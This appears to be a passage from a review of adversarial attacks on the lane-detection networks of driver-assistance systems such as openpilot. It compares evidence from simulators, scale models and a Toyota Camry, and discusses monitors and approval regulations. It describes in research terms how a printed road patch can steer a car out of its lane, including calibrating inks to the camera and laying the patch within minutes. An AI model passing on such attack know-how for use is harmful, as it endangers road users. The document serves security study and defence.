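Cars already have safety functions that don't depend on recognising an attack. Chen and colleagues tested several of them with openpilot 0.9.7 in MetaDrive. The car drove at 50 mph towards a slower vehicle, starting 60 or 230 m behind it. In four scenarios, the vehicle ahead kept a steady speed, accelerated, slowed down or stopped suddenly. In two others, another vehicle cut in or the nearer of two vehicles ahead changed lane. They ran each scenario ten times from each distance, for a total of 120 runs for each type of attack.

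For the steering attack, the researchers altered the network's curvature output by 3% whenever the car crossed a marked area of road. They simulated the car without emergency braking, with braking that used the attacked camera data, and with braking that used an independent sensor.

The simulated driver steered back to the lane centre 2.5 seconds after a lane departure warning or after the car came within half a metre of a line. The driver also braked for collision warnings and other dangers. A further safety check blocked commands outside fixed limits, such as braking harder than 3.5 m/s². The table shows how many accidents each combination prevented during the steering attack.

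| Protection | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Emergency braking, attacked camera data | 40% |
| Emergency braking, independent sensor | 41% |
| Machine-learning controller | 40% |
| Driver | 48% |
| Driver and safety check | 46% |
| Driver, safety check and braking, attacked camera data | 47% |
| Driver, safety check and braking, independent sensor | 53% |

With about 120 runs per row, each figure has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The safety check clearly added little, because it blocks extreme commands and a path that leads gently out of the lane does not require any.

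An independent sensor made no real difference against the steering attack because that attack did not alter the measured distance to the vehicle ahead. When an attack did alter that distance, emergency braking prevented every accident if it used an independent sensor, but only 19% if it used the attacked data.

The simulated brakes also engaged very early. Under the study's formula, a car travelling at 50 mph brakes at 90% of full force when a collision is still 5.9 seconds away. Real systems can brake much later, and in Sato and colleagues' real-car trials the emergency brake never engaged. The 40% figure is therefore probably too optimistic, even for roads with a vehicle ahead.

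Combining protections can make things worse. When the researchers attacked both steering and distance, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, while the driver, safety check and emergency braking together prevented only 50% to 52%. The researchers attribute this to the emergency brake, which overrides the driver. But the driver and safety check without emergency braking prevented only 38%, so the brake cannot be the whole explanation.

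During the steering attack, a driver who reacted in one second prevented 78% of accidents. This fell sharply to 56% to 58% for reaction times of 1.5 to 2 seconds, then more gradually to 48% to 53% for 2.5 to 3 seconds and 40% for 3.5 seconds.

Even the slowest of these drivers did better than a driver could be expected to do against a dirty road patch, which takes a car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds. Either the simulated errors often moved the car more slowly than a patch would, or the driver was already braking for the vehicle ahead. Together, the driver, the safety check and camera-based emergency braking prevented 47% of accidents on a dry road but only 18% when friction was three quarters lower, as on ice.

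The machine-learning controller calculates the steering and acceleration it would expect from the last 0.2 seconds of driving. It keeps a running total of the difference from openpilot's commands:

S_new = max(0, S + |expected command − openpilot's command| − b)

The constant b allows for ordinary differences between the two sets of commands. When S exceeds a threshold, the backup controller takes over until the commands agree again. It prevented 40% of accidents in the steering attack, although it received correct lane positions and distances, as if from a second, unattacked sensor. In the distance attack, it prevented nearly all collisions with the vehicle ahead, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66% of runs, compared with 17.5% without any protection. Correct sensor data are therefore not enough if the backup controller steers poorly.

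## What do tests in simulators, scale models and real cars leave out?

No one has published a test in which a self-steering car drove over a full-size dirty road patch. Sato and colleagues tested the patch in four other ways, each lacking at least one of a printed pattern, real camera images and a moving car. These gaps matter because, in experiments with small model cars, simulators produced failures that did not happen on a physical track and missed others that did. None of the main approval rules includes a lane-keeping test with an adversarial pattern.

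| Test | Patch | Camera images | Car's movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Digital | Real, then altered | Calculated | Left the lane in 97.5% to 100% of scenarios |
| LGSVL simulator | Digital | Simulated | Simulated | Collision in every run |
| Paper road, 1:12 scale | Printed | Real | None | Steering command of 24.5° to the left |
| Toyota Camry | None | Real, but overridden | Real | Hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 trials |
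| Moving car on a full-size patch | Printed | Real | Real | No published test |

### Why image scores mislead

The simplest test runs a lane detector on single images and compares the lines it finds with the correct ones. Sato and Chen argue that the usual accuracy score, the share of lane points within 20 pixels of their true position, is a poor guide to steering. Two lines that run parallel to the real ones can keep a car on course even if both are more than 20 pixels off. The score also gives distant and near points equal weight, although near points matter more for steering, and it does not separate the lines of the car's own lane from those of neighbouring lanes.

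The table compares this score with driving results for four lane detectors connected to openpilot's controller. The attack is a white line drawn on the road, and a search program chooses where to place it. The accuracy figures come from TuSimple images and count only the two lines of the car's own lane. The last column comes from the recorded highway drives.

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, drawn line | Car left its lane on the intended side |
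|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 78% | 90% |
| SCNN | 89% | 72% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 58% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 68% | 30% |

Accuracy did not predict the driving result. LaneATT had the highest accuracy under attack but was the easiest to steer out of its lane. UltraFast did badly on both measures, so Sato and Chen go too far in calling the two sets of results completely opposite.

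In one example, the score ranked the more dangerous result higher. Under a dirty road patch, SCNN scored 79% although its lines curved heavily to one side. PolyLaneNet scored 76%, but its lines ran roughly parallel to the real ones and would have been much safer for a car to follow.

Sato and Chen point out in a 2022 workshop paper that Tesla and openpilot had chosen the types of detector that resist drawn lines better. Tesla used the same type as SCNN, and openpilot used the same type as PolyLaneNet. A manufacturer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked LaneATT.

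*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) proposes a score that is closer to driving but still needs only one image. The program moves a simulated car one step according to the detected lines, then lets it follow the true lane centre for the remaining steps. The score is

max |L_t| / T, over steps t = 1 to T

where L_t is the car's sideways distance from the lane centre at step t. This is cheap enough to compute while a detector is still in training. However, it assumes correct detection from the second step on. A dirty road patch has to mislead about fifteen frames in a row, and a score based on one frame does not capture how that error builds up.

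### Real roads, calculated movement

Recorded drives with altered frames capture how steering errors build up, because each steering command changes the next image. They also keep the scenery, traffic markings and light of a real road, and let researchers try hundreds of patches without endangering anyone.

The car's movement, however, is only calculated. Sato and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which their motion model was off by an average of about 8 cm per tenth of a second, the time a car at 45 mph takes to travel 2 m. When they added random position errors to account for this, it made little difference to the attack. Other gaps are harder to account for. The program inserts the patch in exactly the intended shades of grey, and no other road users can respond to what the attacked car does.

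### Collisions in a simulator

A driving simulator generates its own images, so the car can drive anywhere and collide with objects. Sato and colleagues connected openpilot 0.6.6 to LGSVL and built two scenes: a highway with a concrete barrier on the left, and a local road with a truck in the oncoming lane. The patches were 70 m long, about twice as long as the longest in the recorded drives. The car started 50 or 100 m before the patch, at nine positions between the left and right edges of the lane. It made ten runs from each position.

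In all 360 runs, the car hit the barrier or the truck. It first steered back towards the lane centre from wherever it had started, then turned left once the patch took effect, so the attack did not depend on one particular starting position. But the runs covered only two scenes, and the simulation included neither emergency braking nor a driver.

Simulators are better suited to comparing conditions than to predicting accident rates. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, pairs every unusual route with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, so that any difference in driving comes from the change itself. A test of a dirty road patch could do the same by putting a clean grey patch of the same size on the ordinary route. *Fail2Drive* does not claim that its results carry over directly to real roads, but it defends simulation on the grounds that large-scale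 tests of dangerous situations on real roads are often infeasible, too expensive and unsafe.

### A road made of paper

The digital tests don't show whether the pattern still works after being printed and photographed. To test this, Sato and colleagues printed a highway at 1:12 scale on sheets of paper and laid a printed patch on top. The patch measured 40 cm by 1 m on the floor, representing one 4.8 m wide and 12 m long. They mounted comma.ai's camera device on a tripod in front of it.

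Printers and cameras both distort greys, so the researchers printed a range of greys, photographed them with the same camera and used the results to choose the ink for each point of the pattern. An attacker could do the same on the target road.

Without the patch, openpilot's steering command was 0.9° to the right. With it, the command was 24.5° to the left, compared with 23.4° in the digital design. Under 12 lighting levels, from 15 lux (sunrise or sunset) to 1,210 lux (an overcast midday), the command stayed between 20° and 24° to the left. It also exceeded 23.4° from all 45 camera positions tested.

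This is good evidence that a printed pattern can mislead the network. However, the lighting range leaves out direct sunlight, which can reach about 100,000 lux. The camera adjusts its exposure, so brightness alone may matter little, but sunlight also brings glare and hard shadows. The paper road was dry, flat and free of tyre marks.

The camera never moved, so the test could not show a lane departure. If the steering can turn by only 1.25° per frame, it needs about 20 frames to carry out a command of 24.5°. On recorded drives, 12 m patches pushed the car out of its lane in only 66% of scenarios, although longer patches nearly always succeeded.

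### When simulated failures meet a physical track

Several studies have compared simulators directly with small physical cars. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) used a Donkey Car, a radio-controlled model at 1:16 scale, on a track 11 m long and 52 cm wide. The researchers copied both the car and the track in a simulator. They trained three driving networks for each setting and made sure that all six could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

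In these ordinary laps, the steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the two settings, but the paths differed. The physical car drove less smoothly and corrected its steering more often. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have made the simulator look accurate. The car had no position sensor, so another network estimated its position from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 cm.

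Stocco and colleagues then disturbed the camera images during 642 laps. Most disturbances were ordinary ones, such as noise, blur, fog or changes in brightness. The rest were adversarial. They pushed the steering to one side by adding a fixed pattern of small pixel changes, either throughout the lap or only near a curve.

| Disturbance | Pairs of laps | Same severity in both | Worse in the simulator | Worse on the physical track |
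|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 285 | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| Adversarial | 36 | 56% | 44% | 0% |

Ordinary disturbances caused failures about equally often in simulated laps (69%) and physical laps (72%), but the physical failures were more serious. The car left the track without recovering in 67% of physical laps and 53% of simulated ones.

The adversarial pattern caused 32 failures in 36 simulated laps and 22 in 36 physical laps. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real camera images disrupts the pattern. Most of the difference came from one network, Chauffeur, which failed in 8 of 12 simulated laps and in none of the physical ones. Another network, DAVE-2, failed in every lap in both settings.

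They conclude that researchers can test such attacks in simulators alone, since the simulator never understated the danger. But this conclusion rests on only 36 pairs of laps with one kind of attack. The experiment also left out the effects of printing, lighting and viewing angle, because software added the pattern to the physical car's images. A dirty road patch is subject to all of these effects, but it changes the image much more, so noise is less likely to mask it.

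### The camera images matter most

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) traced the mismatch to its causes by testing another small car in four set-ups. These were a pure simulator, a purely physical test and two hybrids. In one hybrid, the real car moved around a room while its driving software received simulated images. In the other, called mixed reality, the software received the car's real sensor data with virtual objects added.

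The car had to follow a track and avoid obstacles. One driving system used a camera network and the other used lidar. The table shows how many runs ended with the car crashing or leaving the track.

| Driving system and test | Simulator | Real car, simulated images | Mixed reality | Fully physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, hard obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
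| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the simulator, the camera network failed on obstacles that it avoided in reality, possibly because it had learned only from real images. The simulator also showed none of the lidar system's failures. When the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed every run in both settings, so its failures came from faulty detection.

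The simulated car also moved incorrectly. In left turns, for example, its turning circle was 45% too tight. Using a real car removed that error but barely changed how often the camera network failed. There were few runs, but the mixed-reality results matched the physical ones in every row, which suggests realistic images matter more here than realistic movement.

Stocco and colleagues' small car drove at no more than 3 mph, on a single indoor track. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. They warn that a result from a scaled car does not by itself show that the same result would hold for a full-size one. Only 50 of the studies made comparisons involving physical vehicles or hardware together with real surroundings, sensor data and control.

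### Do a monitor's alarms carry over?

Stocco and colleagues also measured model uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and found it higher on the physical car than in the simulator, even in ordinary laps. The difference was negligible for one network, small for another and large for the third. An alarm threshold set in simulation could therefore be too low for the physical car and cause constant false alarms. Developers would have to reset it using data from the physical car, as they would for any new camera or type of road.

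The ranking of situations carried over from the simulator to the physical track better than the values themselves. The researchers took 86 disturbances under which the simulated car had completed its lap and checked whether high uncertainty in the simulator predicted failure on the physical track.

| Uncertainty in the simulator | Disturbances | Failed on the physical track |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 42 | 21 (50%) |
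| Below the median | 44 | 4 (9%) |

Testing only the first group would have halved the physical work and still found 21 of the 25 failures. All four missed failures were serious, meaning the car left the track and did not recover. They make up 19% of the 21 serious failures. The paper describes this as missing just 5%, which is their share of all 86 tests.

These results support using simulated uncertainty to decide what to test physically, but they don't show that an alarm that a patch triggers in a simulator would also go off on a road. Jiao and colleagues observed the drop in openpilot's confidence, which they use as a warning sign, only in altered recordings and in LGSVL. Real camera noise could add to that drop, or lower confidence on ordinary roads so much that the drop no longer stands out.

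### A real Camry with false lane lines

LGSVL did not simulate a production car's safety functions, so Sato and colleagues installed openpilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry. The car drove at about 28 mph on a rarely used dead-end road, where they had placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They replaced the output of the lane detection network with values from a simulated attack instead of laying a patch.

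The vehicle hit the boxes in all ten attacked trials, five times with its front and five with its side. In ten trials without the attack, it never touched them. The group's February 2021 workshop paper reports the same ten collisions, and the 2022 workshop paper on lane detectors adds no vehicle test.

The safety functions failed for different reasons:

- Lane departure warning stayed silent because it used the same corrupted lane lines.
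- Adaptive cruise control had no vehicle ahead to respond to.
- Forward collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.
- Automatic emergency braking never engaged. According to the Camry's manual, it does so only when a collision is extremely likely.

At 28 mph, a car covers 5.8 m in 0.46 seconds. Even if the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment of the warning, it would have hit the boxes at about 20 mph. A parked car might have triggered the brakes sooner, because designers tune automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians, and because cardboard reflects radar poorly.

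Ten collisions in ten trials are statistically compatible with a true collision rate as low as 74%. More importantly, the false lines came from an earlier simulated drive and did not depend on what the Camry's camera recorded. With a real patch, the view changes as the car drifts, and the network may detect the true lane again. The trials show what happens if the network keeps making these errors, but not whether a patch on that road would cause them.

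The small-car results make this gap more serious, because real movement mattered less in those experiments than real images, and the Camry test included only real movement. A mixed-reality test could include both. Software would draw the patch into the camera feed of a real car on an empty track and adjust it as the car moved. Nobody would have to lay anything on the road, but the car's position would have to be known very precisely. The small-car study used motion-capture cameras accurate to less than a millimetre, which would be hard to match outdoors.

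### Why nobody has tested the full-size patch

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* notes the most obvious obstacle to testing on real roads, which is that altering a public road without permission is illegal. Its sunlight attack avoids this because the canopy stands on private property. Sato and colleagues could not get access to a private test track. They also decided against putting a patch on the dead-end road because laying and removing it would have blocked other vehicles.

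Such concerns would not hold back an attacker. Sato and colleagues estimate that two people could lay one piece of an adhesive patch in 5 to 10 seconds, so eight pieces would take one to two minutes, and they could spread the work over several visits if necessary.

On the Camry, openpilot engaged only above about 28 mph, so the test can't be done slowly in a car park. It needs enough space for the car to leave its lane at that speed and stop safely. It would also have to protect the driver, who must not intervene until the car has crossed the line.

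Closed software limits which cars researchers can test. When Sato and colleagues chose openpilot, it was the only production system with public code, and the researchers who attacked a Tesla had to reverse-engineer its software first. The effect of a dirty road patch on most cars with lane centering is therefore unknown.

Software also changes faster than researchers can test it. The recorded drives used openpilot 0.7.0 and the simulator used 0.6.6, so even the original evidence comes from two different versions. Both steered by lane lines, but current openpilot does not. LG stopped developing the LGSVL simulator at the start of 2022, so repeating the simulator tests now means maintaining old software or rebuilding the scenes in another simulator.

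The lack of a convincing road test may have slowed the response to these attacks. In 2022, Sato and Chen wrote that they knew of no production system with a defence against adversarial attacks. They thought the effort of laying a patch and the lack of demonstrations under realistic conditions might have made people too optimistic.

### What approval rules require

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve a type of car before it can be sold, and UN regulations set many of the conditions. Several of these regulations apply to lane keeping, including UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment, which sets requirements and a functional test for automatic steering that keeps a car in its lane. The test does not include an adversarial pattern.

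UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, where the driver may look away until the car gives an alert. In the track test, the car must hold a stable position in its lane for at least five minutes. The test covers different speeds and curves, a swerving vehicle ahead and another vehicle close alongside. Other tests involve obstacles and vehicles that cut in. A camera running at 20 frames per second records 6,000 frames in five minutes, but if the lane markings are ordinary, none of those frames contains anything designed to mislead the network.

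UN Regulation 171 applies to Level 2 systems, including lane centering, and has been in force since September 2024. It combines track tests and drives on public roads with a review of the manufacturer's safety evidence. Much of it concerns whether the driver stays attentive. It does not prescribe a test with an adversarial pattern.

Deliberate attacks fall under UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks to a vehicle, take measures against them and test whether those measures work. Its list of threats mostly covers communications, software updates, stored data and access to the car's electronics. A printed pattern on the road doesn't fit this list well, because the attacker never touches the car or its software. Manufacturers must also consider relevant risks that are not on the list, so an authority could ask about road patches, but the regulation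 contains no specific test that requires the authority to do so.

The United States has no comparable approval step. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards, as it is now doing with openpilot.

Two ISO documents guide developers but are not laws. One of them, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Developers following it should identify and test conditions that trigger such hazards, such as glare or worn lines. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers a tyre mark that happens to bend the detected lane but not the same pattern laid on purpose, which is a matter for security engineers.

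ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this kind of work to AI in road vehicles. It covers training data, testing, monitoring in use and the argument that the finished system is safe enough. This includes robustness to changed inputs, but the document sets no adversarial test with a pass mark. Developers therefore decide whether to test a lane-keeping network against a dirty road patch before selling it.
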